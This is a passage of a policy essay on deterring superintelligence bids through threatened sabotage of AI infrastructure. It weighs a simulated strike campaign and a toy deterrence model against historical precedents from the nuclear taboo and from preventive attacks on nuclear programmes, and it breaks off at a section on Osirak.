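| Medium | Both | Little increase in peak delay, but later attacks remain effective |
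| Maximal | Both, and then 90% of new compute every month | The most effective, but requires a continuing campaign |

Strikes on data centers alone accomplish little because more compute is added each year than the year before. Striking the chip factories as well would stop the supply of replacements. Fewer than about a dozen plants make the most advanced chips and packaging, and losing them would probably remove more than 90% of future compute for years. But factory strikes work best while AI is immature. By the time powerful models give governments a reason to attack, the defender has already installed most of the chips it needs.

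The defender can also redistribute the compute that survives. In one variant, the government gives nine-tenths of it to the leading company, which uses it all for AI research. This nearly cancels the effect of the medium attack. After an attack on the supply chain alone, the leading company can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. So a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, might speed up the American project it was meant to stop.

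The overall estimate is a delay of roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every scenario. Even that would require the attacker to hit several dozen sites, many with more than one building or grid connection to destroy.

Two of the simulation's assumptions probably make the delays too short. One is that the defender will spend whatever it takes to keep to its original schedule, but investors and insurers might abandon an industry under bombardment. The other is that attacks target only compute and the plants that produce it, but IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that the MAIM argument also covers strikes on the energy infrastructure needed for training. The simulation also assumes that the attacker can find and destroy its targets, which may make the delays too long, since a real attacker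 might fail.

A delay of this length will not hold back a determined bidder indefinitely. By the time the bidder has rebuilt, it has better algorithms, and its rivals must attack again or accept defeat. *Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion without a simulation. It argues that deterrence can slow AI progress but probably not halt it, because improvements in algorithms and hardware will eventually make large data centers unnecessary for pushing AI beyond today's frontier.

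But a few years could matter a great deal to a bidder trying to be first. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay from November 2025, estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, which it equates to a lead of one to two years. A three-year delay that affected only the United States would more than erase that lead. Such a delay might also allow enough time for diplomacy. Hendrycks and Khoja propose relying on MAIM for only some years, until states can move to a regime with better verification.

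The two readings differ mainly over what would happen during the delay. If the victim struck back and set its rival back equally, their relative positions would stay the same. The victim would probably also move its surviving project to fortified sites under military control and become less willing to admit inspectors. A small strike with an offer of talks might do less harm to diplomacy, but in the simulation small strikes cause hardly any delay. Negotiators would do better if the threat alone made the bidder back down, because they could start work before any attack had taken place. That would happen only if the bidder were frightened enough of losing a few years, which depends on the values of k and L.

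### Escalation between nuclear powers

The United States and China could each answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons itself. The simulation has fewer targets, but several dozen attacks on the mainland of a nuclear power would still be hard to present as a limited operation.

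Even people who want governments to plan for strikes acknowledge the danger. The CNAS report recommends that Washington use a scenario exercise to work out when and how it might act against a Chinese AGI project. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), published on the news site Futurism, presented this as a call to consider bombing. But a French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, quotes the report as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

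A war could also begin by mistake. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state that wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data center, perhaps because the rival has started to hide its work. The state fires missiles at the site to keep its threat credible. They add that deterrence requires leaders on both sides to understand that a bid for superintelligence may bring sabotage. A leader who doesn't understand this could make a bid without meaning to provoke anyone.

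Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a race without MAIM might be at least as likely to end in war as one with it. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose all-out preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. With an escalation ladder, such a country could try something less drastic first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the greater nuclear risk, and the available evidence does not settle the question.

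In the model, the danger of escalation raises C. That increase alone can stop a government from carrying out sabotage, or it can bring the government so close to holding back that a little more condemnation would stop it.

### Hardening and dispersal

A bidder can reduce the threat by protecting its project. Cyberattacks would probably lose their effect first. After a few serious incidents, companies might disconnect their most sensitive computers from outside networks, separate their development teams and screen staff more carefully. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a frontier project could use large numbers of its own AI systems to find and fix security flaws. These defenses could leave missiles as the only threat, and the narrow version of the norm would then weaken deterrence as much as the wide one.

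Better security would also rule out model theft, which neither version of the norm forbids. Wildeford and Delaney note that China could probably steal an advanced model if it wanted to. A rival that can copy the winner's model has less need to destroy it, since the copy narrows the gap between them.

Dispersal also makes the upper rungs harder to carry out, because the attacker has to find and hit more sites. RAND researchers propose it as a better basis for stability than MAIM. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure, and the United States and China to formally pledge not to attack each other's AI progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on developments that stabilized the Cold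 War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr argues that peace held during the Cold War because neither superpower could expect to get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on each side being able to attack first and succeed.

The RAND approach gives up the leverage that MAIM's supporters want to keep. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily fortified race would invite panic. They also expect protection to be expensive enough to slow a project down, which would serve some of MAIM's purposes. For now, developers seem to be concentrating their computing power in giant clusters because of the demands of communication, power supply and regulation, according to the simulation. If training across many distant sites becomes practical, developers will have less reason to concentrate, and strikes will be less useful whether or not a norm prohibits them.

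### The price at three strengths of threat

The earlier model can show how the deterrence lost to the norm varies with V, the value that the attacker might place on delaying the bid. Suppose an attack delays the bidder and leaves it half the prize, so that p has to exceed 0.53 to deter it. The material loss C stays at 60, and S is again the loss from condemnation. Each row gives a different range for V, and the bidder thinks every value in that range is equally likely.

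| Threat | Range of V | No norm (S = 0) | Weak norm (S = 40) | Strong norm (S = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0–100 | p = 0.40, bid goes ahead | p = 0, bid goes ahead | p = 0, bid goes ahead |
| Moderate | 0–200 | p = 0.70, threat deters | p = 0.50, bid goes ahead | p = 0.20, bid goes ahead |
| Strong | 100–300 | p = 1.00, threat deters | p = 1.00, threat deters | p = 0.70, threat deters |

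If the threat is weak, the bid goes ahead with or without the norm, so the norm doesn't reduce deterrence, and it prevents a war that would otherwise have had a 40% chance of starting. If the threat is strong, a government that fears for its survival still attacks often enough to deter the bid, even though attacking brings disgrace. The norm undermines deterrence when the threat is of intermediate strength, because even the norm's weaker form then lets the bid go ahead. A norm of that strength did no harm in the previous section, where a successful attack ended the project permanently. When an attack only delays the project, the threat deters by a smaller margin, so a smaller reduction in it is enough to let the bid go ahead.

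The threat of physical strikes probably deters the two leading powers to different degrees. In the simulation, a Chinese first strike on American compute is almost infeasible, because China would have more targets to hit than the United States would and forces less able to reach them. A strike would also damage the supply of Nvidia chips that China's own AI industry relies on. An American strike on China's smaller stock of compute would be easier, though still very dangerous. CNAS finds that the pursuit of AGI is more central to Silicon Valley than to Chinese developers, so the threat of strikes seems weakest against the country more likely to make a bid. A norm against strikes would therefore give up little deterrence of an American bid and perhaps more of a Chinese one.

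There is no comparable estimate for cyberattacks and covert sabotage. If those methods can delay a project substantially, they may provide most of the deterrence worth keeping, which the wide version of the norm would weaken but the narrow version would not.

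## What did self-deterrence do to nuclear threats?

The figures so far are invented, but the conflict they illustrate has a precedent. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear threats for its security while more and more people, at home and abroad, came to think that carrying them out would be an outrage. American officials complained about this trend and spent several years trying to reverse it. They failed, but nuclear deterrence survived, partly for reasons that don't apply to the sabotage of AI projects.

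### Where self-deterrence comes from

Michaels (2024), in *Rethinking the Relevance of Self-Deterrence*, traces the term "self-deterrence" to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when it usually referred to the worry that NATO would not dare to use its nuclear weapons, for instance against an army that had already entered West Germany. The political scientist Robert Jervis soon developed the idea more carefully, arguing that imagined dangers can deter a state as well as real ones. In the 1930s Britain overestimated the damage German bombers could do, which weakened its policy toward Germany. Richard Ned Lebow extended the idea to include the political, moral and psychological consequences that leaders expect to face at home.

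In 1987 the historian John Lewis Gaddis applied the idea of self-deterrence to the American record from 1945 to 1958. He argued that moral considerations help explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons again, though Tannenwald notes that his essay does not link them to the growth of a taboo. In *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts*, Paul (1995) asked whether countries without nuclear weapons had gone to war counting on their opponents' restraint. In 2004 Scott Sagan attributed self-deterrence to pressure from important allies or public opinion. He preferred to call non-use a "tradition", which states keep up mainly out of prudence and concern about precedent.

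Michaels defines self-deterrence most broadly, as any restraint that comes from fear of consequences the adversary has not threatened. Fear of the burden of occupying a conquered country would count. But bombing a data center doesn't require occupying the country, so a norm against strikes would work mainly through fears about morality, reputation, allies, public opinion and precedent.

Moral beliefs can restrain a leader even when nobody is watching. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered a halt to further atomic attacks and told the cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. A leader who felt the same way about sabotaging AI facilities would reject covert operations as well as open ones.

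Reputation matters only if others find out what a state has done, but the consequences can be severe. In the First World War both sides used poison gas on the battlefield but refused to use it on enemy cities. Michaels writes that governments feared not only retaliation but also alienating neutral countries and drawing them into the war on the enemy's side. In 1957 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, predicted that if the United States used nuclear weapons in a local conflict, the world would see it as "a ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier".

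Allies can withdraw help as well as approval. Israel depended on American arms and money during the Cold War, and its military planners assumed they would have only a few days to fight before outside pressure stopped them. Voters can punish leaders directly. American polls began to show majorities against the first use of nuclear weapons in the mid-1950s, well before most leaders considered ruling it out.

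Paul argues that a government that used nuclear weapons successfully would set a precedent, giving other nuclear states an argument for doing the same and non-nuclear states a reason to build their own bombs. A state that bombed a rival's data center would similarly have to worry about attacks on its own.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is relevant to AI because the attack being considered was conventional. President Kennedy rejected a surprise air strike and ordered a blockade instead. In Michaels's account, he rejected the strike largely because advisers saw it as Pearl Harbor in reverse. Under Secretary of State George Ball warned that it would "alienate a great part of the civilized world". Kennedy also feared that the Soviets would seize West Berlin in response and that allies would blame Washington, although Moscow's public warning the month before had not mentioned Berlin. If concern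 for reputation could hold back a strike on nuclear missiles close to the American coast, it could also hold back a strike on a data center, which poses a much less obvious danger.

### Restraint in Korea

When the Korean War began in 1950, neither North Korea nor China had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had tested its first only the year before. In the early years of the nuclear age, the United States had first a monopoly and then an overwhelming advantage. Tannenwald counts its decision not to use nuclear weapons in those years among the cases that fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain.

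Truman recoiled at the idea of using the bomb in Korea. In *Deterrence, Norms, and the Uncomfortable Realities of a New Nuclear Age*, Brown (2020) gives national interest far more weight than morality, but still attributes Truman's restraint to both the nuclear taboo and a belief that victory would not require nuclear weapons. By this account, the same two factors ruled out General Douglas MacArthur's original plan, which called for up to fifty nuclear weapons and a belt of radioactive cobalt to keep enemy reinforcements out.

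President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, was more willing than Truman to consider using nuclear weapons to end the Korean War. Some senior officials discussed the option openly and apparently seriously, and had plans for it. Eisenhower and Dulles did not think using the bomb would be wrong in itself, but Tannenwald finds that both men connected hostile opinion at home and abroad with an emerging taboo, which they resented as a limit on their freedom to act. Truman's restraint seems to have come partly from conscience, and Eisenhower's more from concern about how others would react.

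The Korean War does not show how much the norm contributed. Tannenwald lists several other reasons why nuclear states may have held back in these years, including a shortage of bombs, a lack of readiness and chance. In the model, S was one of several factors against using nuclear weapons, and the decision might have gone either way.

China sent its army against American forces in Korea in 1950, when hardly any tradition of non-use existed, so the Chinese can't have relied on one. The war therefore also doesn't show that the norm had already weakened the American threat. Vietnam offers better evidence. Paul quotes McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, as saying that President Nixon could not make the kind of nuclear threat in 1969 that he believed Eisenhower had used successfully in Korea. Tannenwald writes that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger might talk about using a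 nuclear weapon on North Vietnam, but they knew that other people's beliefs constrained them even if they did not share those beliefs. The taboo had grown stronger since Korea, but the Soviet arsenal had also grown, so the taboo was probably not the only reason the threat had lost force.

### Washington's campaign against the taboo

In October 1953, a few months after the Korean armistice, Dulles told the National Security Council that "we must manage to remove the taboo from the use of these weapons". The State Department had already identified a need to reduce the "moral stigma" attached to them. The new Joint Chiefs, the heads of the armed services, worried that the Korean War had set a precedent by ending without nuclear use. According to Tannenwald, the United States opposed a taboo because it would deny the country the right it claimed to rely on nuclear weapons for its security.

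The administration had two practical reasons to resist. It thought small "tactical" nuclear weapons for the battlefield were more cost-effective than conventional forces. It also wanted its nuclear threats to be more credible to adversaries, which required making nuclear use seem acceptable.

The armed services wrote nuclear weapons into their ordinary war plans. A policy document approved that October described the weapons as available for use like any other munitions, and in December 1954 NATO adopted a plan to answer a Soviet conventional attack with tactical nuclear weapons. Dulles argued in speeches and articles that the distinction between nuclear and conventional arms was false. He pointed out that bombers had destroyed German cities without atomic bombs, and that newer nuclear weapons could confine their damage largely to chosen targets. The government also withheld information about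 radiation and kept peace groups under surveillance. Some of this may have been meant to impress Moscow, but Tannenwald finds overwhelming evidence that a primary purpose was to counter revulsion at nuclear weapons among Americans and allied publics.

Throughout the 1940s and 1950s, the Soviet Union proposed bans on the use of nuclear weapons while building its own. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council launched the Stockholm petition against the bomb, which quickly gathered 500 million signatures. Tannenwald calls this "normative power politics", the attempt to discredit weapons that give a rival an advantage. Michaels, drawing on Lawrence Freedman's work, recommends a similar deterrence strategy of finding out what the adversary already fears and making those fears worse. A government whose data centers were easy to hit would have the same reason to promote a norm against strikes,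 whether or not it thought strikes were wrong. People could still sincerely support the norm, just as the Stockholm petition expressed what a great many of its signers felt while also serving Soviet strategy.

By the end of the decade Eisenhower and Dulles accepted that their campaign had failed. In 1958 Eisenhower estimated that two-thirds of the world and half of the American public opposed massive retaliation. He said that even the new thermonuclear weapons were not "as powerful as is world opinion today" in shaping American policy. Dulles still expected attitudes to change eventually.

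The people making the threat believed that the norm weakened it, and they spent years acting on that belief. This does not show that their adversaries discounted the threat.

### Wars against nuclear-armed states

Paul counts ten significant wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to the early 1990s. The non-nuclear side started five of them: China's intervention in Korea, the Vietnamese offensives against American forces, the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973, Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Iraq's attacks on Israel in 1991. Paul argues that the attackers dared to act partly because they expected the nuclear taboo to hold, and examines the 1973 and 1982 wars in detail.

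By one account, Israel had 20 to 25 nuclear weapons in 1973. Egypt's leaders knew about the program and allowed for it in their war plan. They planned to cross the Suez Canal, destroy the Israeli defensive line on the far bank and then stop. The war was meant to last about three weeks and lead the superpowers to force negotiations. Egypt's leaders judged that Israel would not use nuclear weapons to keep the Sinai, which it had occupied since 1967, as long as its heartland was safe. They also expected the United States to restrain Israel.

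Argentina wanted to seize the Falklands and then negotiate while holding them. Its ruling junta considered whether Britain would use nuclear weapons if it was losing a conventional war, and dismissed this as highly improbable because it would anger the world and the superpowers would step in. Some British ships apparently did carry nuclear depth charges to the South Atlantic. The junta was right that Britain would not use nuclear weapons, but it was wrong about most other things, including whether Britain would fight. Its diplomats had advised that Britain would probably only break off relations and impose sanctions.

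In both cases the taboo is hard to separate from the low stakes. Even without a taboo, Britain had little reason to destroy Argentine cities over distant islands. Paul's evidence about what the leaders thought also rests partly on interviews and letters from 1990, eight years after one war and seventeen after the other. And a list of wars that happened leaves out any attacks that nuclear weapons prevented. Larger studies avoid some of this problem and reach similar conclusions. One, by Daniel Geller, examined 393 international confrontations between 1946 and 1976 and found no apparent deterrent effect when a nuclear state faced a non-nuclear one.

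The findings fit the model fairly well. Egypt and Argentina kept V low by limiting their aims, so even a moderate S was enough to make nuclear use unlikely. A superintelligence bidder that relied on salami slicing would also keep V low. Paul suggests that the taboo also encourages low-level harassment, because the harasser can be confident that the reply will be limited. His example is Pakistani activity in Indian-controlled Kashmir.

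### How the norm holds up in surveys

Attackers who rely on the nuclear taboo are taking a dangerous risk if people would abandon it under pressure. Several researchers have tested whether people would do so by presenting the public with imaginary crises and varying the details. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a strike on al-Qaeda and varied how effective nuclear weapons would be compared with conventional ones. Brown reports that 77.2 percent would support using nuclear weapons when they were twice as effective. Sagan and Valentino later described a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike would save the lives of American soldiers, and 59 percent supported the strike. The researchers concluded that moral norms put only weak limits on what the public would accept.

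Related surveys in Britain, France and Israel had similar results. Other things being equal, though, people preferred conventional weapons, and their support for nuclear use fell as expected civilian deaths rose.

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran one of the American experiments, adding questions about what respondents knew of international law and moral norms and changing the wording to test whether moral arguments mattered. They found that ethical and legal rules against targeting civilians had a significant effect on opinion. Other studies found that support for nuclear use fell when people learned more about its disadvantages. The public's restraint thus seems to depend heavily on which considerations people have in mind, and in a real crisis the government, its opponents and foreign leaders would all try to influence that.

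Surveys also measure only one source of self-deterrence, domestic public opinion. In Cold War crisis simulations, members of the American policy elite worried about looking like warmongers, and Eisenhower gave way to opinion around the world as well as at home. Still, if most Americans would approve of a nuclear strike that worked better than the alternatives, a president who could convince them that a missile attack would stop a superintelligence bid might face little opposition at home and be deterred mostly by the reaction abroad.

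A norm that looks stronger than it is can be worse than either a strong norm or no norm. Paul warns that exaggerated faith in the tradition of nuclear non-use could lead to catastrophe, and notes that Israel reportedly put its nuclear forces on alert in 1973 and again in 1991. In the model, a bidder that estimates the chance of attack at 0.20 goes ahead. If the true chance is 0.65, both the bid and the strike will probably happen.

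### Why nuclear deterrence survived

The taboo did not end nuclear deterrence between the great powers, partly because it prohibits first use but not retaliation. A government that answers a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons is responding to the worst possible violation of the norm, so it has relatively little disgrace to fear. In 1996 the World Court advised that the use or threat of nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this held in extreme cases of self-defense, when a state's survival was at stake. Deterrence of nuclear attack relies on the threat to retaliate in such cases.

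Sabotage of a superintelligence bid would normally be the first use of force. The attacker could claim that its survival was at stake, but other governments would have to take its word about a future danger, whereas they could see the destruction from a nuclear attack for themselves. A norm modeled on the nuclear taboo would still allow a state to bomb data centers in reply to the bombing of its own. The threat of such retaliation would help protect data centers but would not deter superintelligence bids. Threats of sabotage are therefore closer to the nuclear threats that the taboo weakened most, those against enemies that had not used nuclear weapons.

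Some of those threats may have worked anyway. NATO kept threatening to answer a conventional invasion with nuclear weapons, although Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk, who served in the 1960s, indicated that they would never advise a president to use them first. The Soviet Union never invaded. It may never have intended to, but if it did, even a small chance of nuclear use may have been enough to deter it, because the damage would have been so great.

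In the model, raising L from 150 to 10,000 lowers the chance of attack needed for deterrence from 43 percent to about 1 percent. A norm that cut the chance of attack from 70 to 20 percent would therefore stop a threat against a data center from deterring, but a nuclear threat would still deter.

The danger that a strike on a nuclear power's data centers would lead to nuclear war raises L as well as C. Paul thinks deterrence holds between two nuclear-armed states because neither can rule out such escalation. But a bidder might reasonably conclude that its rival is more afraid of escalation, because the rival would have to strike first.

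States could also turn to less destructive means. The Kennedy administration expanded conventional forces so that the United States would depend less on nuclear weapons. The Soviets built up their own conventional forces in the late 1960s so that they would not have to start using tactical nuclear weapons in a war with NATO. Both sides could use tanks, aircraft and soldiers to make up for much of what the taboo took away from nuclear threats. Conventional forces were expensive, which was one reason Eisenhower had wanted to treat nuclear weapons as ordinary ones.

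For AI, the less destructive means are cyberattacks and covert sabotage. Under the narrow version of the norm against strikes, a government could invest in these, as Kennedy did in conventional forces, but there is much less evidence that they would work than there was for tank divisions.

### Disputes over no-first-use pledges

A no-first-use pledge turns the taboo into declared policy. China made one immediately after its first nuclear test in 1964, the Soviet Union in 1982 and India in 1999. The United States, Britain and France have promised only that they will not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, except those that attack in alliance with a nuclear power.

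American leaders resisted a full pledge not to use nuclear weapons first because they had promised to defend their allies, with first use if necessary. In the 1960s, officials recommended more limited assurances, partly to fend off demands for a full pledge. Critics thought the threat of first use had already lost its value. George Ball, by then out of office, wrote in 1983 that any country that broke the taboo first by using a hydrogen bomb would suffer "universal condemnation". If leaders on both sides knew this, the United States would give up little by making the pledge. The opposing view is that an enemy who is merely unsure about first use has some reason to be careful, and a pledge might remove that doubt.

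Governments seem to find these pledges easier to make when they have good conventional forces. Russia abandoned the Soviet pledge in 1993, after its army had weakened. Pakistan, much weaker than India in conventional arms, turned down India's proposal for a joint pledge and offered to discuss a general non-aggression pact. By the same logic, a state with excellent hackers and spies would lose little by renouncing strikes on AI facilities, while one that had only missiles would give up its whole threat. A state that could not carry out the attack would also lose little by promising not to try. China may be such a state, since the 2026 simulation of strikes suggests it has almost no prospect of destroying enough American computing power.

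Rivals may not believe such promises. Brown argues that China could be tempted to break its pledge in a war over Taiwan by using low-yield nuclear weapons against Taiwanese bases, which might reduce its losses in an invasion and keep the United States out. A pledge that nobody trusts does little to weaken deterrence or to reassure anyone. RAND's proposal that Washington and Beijing promise not to attack each other's AI progress would face the same problem.

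### A treaty that also bans threats

The taboo lets governments threaten nuclear attacks they would be ashamed to carry out, but Article 1 of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids members to "use or threaten to use" nuclear weapons (text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, ICRC). Members also may not make, possess or host them. *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017) reports that 122 states voted for the treaty on July 7, 2017. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. No nuclear-armed state joined the negotiations.

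The nuclear powers objected to the treaty on grounds similar to Dulles's. In a joint statement, the United States, Britain and France said it would not eliminate a single weapon and ignored the security concerns that "continue to make nuclear deterrence necessary". They added that they did not intend ever to become parties to it, according to TASS's *UK, US, France not to sign nuclear weapons ban treaty*. The Dutch delegation considered the treaty incompatible with the Netherlands' NATO obligations.

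Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons openly want to discredit deterrence. At the treaty's first review conference, which ended in New York on December 4, 2026, its members adopted by consensus a declaration attacking "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", as quoted in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). But the nuclear powers remain outside the treaty, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* counted 95 signatories and 74 ratifications in September 2025.

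So far the treaty has not visibly weakened nuclear threats, and in 2026 its members expressed alarm that states were relying on them more. But the earlier taboo also developed against the wishes of nuclear powers. From 1961, non-aligned countries used their majority in the UN General Assembly to pass resolutions against nuclear use, and American officials repeatedly felt obliged to show progress on arms control in response. The taboo took many years to develop, and Tannenwald thinks it had enough time partly because nuclear weapons spread slowly. A norm against attacking AI facilities may have much less time to develop.

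Such a norm could also be stricter than the taboo. If states modeled it on the treaty, a government would violate the norm just by publishing an escalation ladder that ended in strikes, and MAIM would be illegitimate even if no one carried out an attack.

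## What happened when states considered attacking rivals' nuclear programmes?

The nuclear taboo restrains governments that already have nuclear weapons, but rivals facing a superintelligence bid have to decide whether to stop something dangerous before it exists. Governments have faced that decision over nuclear programmes since the Second World War. Most eventually came to see acquiring nuclear weapons as illegitimate, but they also objected to peacetime attacks on one another's nuclear facilities. This is the closest precedent for a norm against superintelligence bids alongside a norm against attacking AI facilities.

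### Preventive war against the Soviet Union

The historian Marc Trachtenberg has shown that preventive war against the Soviet Union had serious supporters in the American government while the United States still had its early nuclear advantage. In August 1950 one of them, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews, said in a public speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. President Truman's administration disowned the speech, and a week later Truman told the public that Americans did not believe in preventive war.

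NSC 68, the secret strategy paper Truman had received that April, raised a practical and a moral objection to an attack. It predicted that an atomic attack would not force Moscow to surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Scott Silverstone, a political scientist at West Point, gives the moral objection much of the credit for American restraint in the early Cold War. He finds that it had faded by the 1990s, when officials considered attacking North Korea. But the moral objection was not tested on its own in 1950, because officials did not expect an attack to succeed.

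### China's program, 1960–64

President Kennedy feared that a Chinese nuclear test would be the worst event of the 1960s. The head of his arms control agency recalled him wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy China's few nuclear facilities. Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy later dismissed such discussions as mere talk, but *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that officials went much further.

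In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. The options included sabotage by Nationalist Chinese from Taiwan, a naval blockade, conventional air raids and a tactical nuclear strike. But their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, called overt force unrealistic because China might retaliate, the war might spread, and the United States would struggle to justify its actions internationally. The Chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly backed down.

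In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or let the United States do so. Khrushchev replied that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained. He could also hardly be seen working with Washington against a fellow communist state.

American officials then considered attacking China's nuclear programme without Khrushchev's help. When the Nationalist leader's son proposed a commando raid in September 1963, Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men to a site as remote as Baotou without being shot down. In December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for conventional bombing. The plan required a great many sorties, which is probably why the Chiefs proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same targets.

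In April 1964, Robert Johnson of the State Department's planning staff became the first civilian to analyze in detail an attack on China's nuclear program. He thought an attack would remove India's immediate reason for building a bomb and might discourage Japan from building one too. But American intelligence might have missed some of the targets. Even a successful attack would delay China by perhaps four or five years, after which it would probably have a new program underground, behind better air defenses. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Critics would accuse the United States of risking war, of refusing to accept communist China as a major power, and of racism for singling China out. Johnson had already concluded that a nuclear-armed China would be cautious, so he did not think the threat justified these risks.

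On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided to let the Chinese test go ahead. They preferred this to "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action" and would consider an attack only if the United States and China were already fighting. Johnson was also weeks away from an election in which he was running as the peace candidate. Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador once more, without success, and China exploded its first bomb on October 16.

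The test showed that an attack might have gone badly wrong. American analysts had assumed that the bomb would use plutonium from a reactor they thought they had found at Baotou. The bomb instead used enriched uranium, which a plant at Lanzhou had been making since January. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant intact. Robert Johnson, relying on faulty intelligence, had thought that plant might never be finished.

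Burr and Richelson's account contains hardly any argument that attacking China would be wrong in itself. Officials worried about war, failure and what other countries would think. World opinion mattered, but foreign approval would not have helped them locate the targets.

Robert Johnson also argued that if countries agreed on treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, they might accept an attack on a state that flouted those treaties. No such treaty existed, and he expected China to test a bomb before anyone could negotiate one. Even in Washington there was not yet much of a norm against acquiring nuclear weapons. In 1961 the State Department's planning director had suggested encouraging India, and perhaps helping it, to test a bomb before China did, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk rejected the idea.

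Johnson opposed even a public threat. In September 1964 a senior colleague wanted Rusk to hint in a speech that the United States might attack. Johnson objected that a warning would help China foil the attack, raise fears of war abroad and give Beijing a justification for its bomb. MAIM relies on public warnings, so its supporters would have to answer the same objections.

### Attacks that governments considered and abandoned

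In 1968 states signed the treaty Robert Johnson had imagined, the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT). Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology. Carl Robichaud, writing in the magazine Asterisk, compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". After India's nuclear test in 1974, exporting countries tightened their controls and many more states joined the treaty. Robichaud writes that military force, sanctions and security guarantees were among the things that supported the regime, but he thinks the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than any of them.

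Attacks on nuclear programs have been rare, and most took place during wars that had already begun. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions after 1941 when the facilities or materials of a state without nuclear weapons were targeted. He also describes many plans that were never carried out.

| Possible attack | What stood in the way |
|---|---|
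| Soviet Union on South Africa, 1970s | Moscow asked for American help and did not get it |
| India on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, 1980s | Fear of international condemnation, among other reasons |
| United States on North Korea, 1994 | The expected military cost, then a diplomatic agreement |
| United States on Syria, 2007 | Fear of the political reaction |

Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's nuclear facility at Kahuta, but her government called it off at the last minute. Officials in New Delhi feared that "the international community would condemn us" (quoted in Fuhrmann). However, Pakistan was considering attacks on Indian installations at about the same time, so India had those to protect as well as its reputation.

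The Syrian case is better evidence that condemnation can restrain a government, because President George W. Bush thought a strike would succeed. In 2007 Israel's prime minister asked him to bomb a reactor that Syria was secretly building. Bush wrote in his memoir that the air force could destroy it, "no sweat". He declined because bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification "would create severe blowback".

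*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines when states attacked, or considered attacking, nuclear infrastructure between 1941 and 2000. Fuhrmann and Kreps find that a state is more likely to attack when it thinks the other side might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive, and that it will accept serious consequences to prevent this. An earlier version of the paper challenges the view that fear of retaliation or condemnation deters such attacks. A history of violent conflict between the two states is also a strong predictor (coefficient 2.845, standard error 1.006). Another team obtained the same result from the original data and code in 2020, which confirms the calculation but cannot show that the pattern would hold outside this small set of cases.

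These findings do not rule out the restraint that Bush described. The prospect of condemnation may restrain governments mainly after they have begun to plan an attack, as seems to have happened in New Delhi. Researchers who count planning as well as bombing could miss that effect. It is also hard to measure how much disgrace a government expected. The safest conclusion is that leaders who feel seriously threatened discount condemnation, as the earlier model predicts.

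Fuhrmann adds that every attack on a state without nuclear weapons targeted a non-democracy, although several democracies also pursued the bomb. He suggests that authoritarian governments seem more likely to misuse nuclear weapons. The US might well see a Chinese bid for superintelligence this way, but China and Russia would have little reason to be reassured that an American bid came from a democracy.

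### Osirak, 1981

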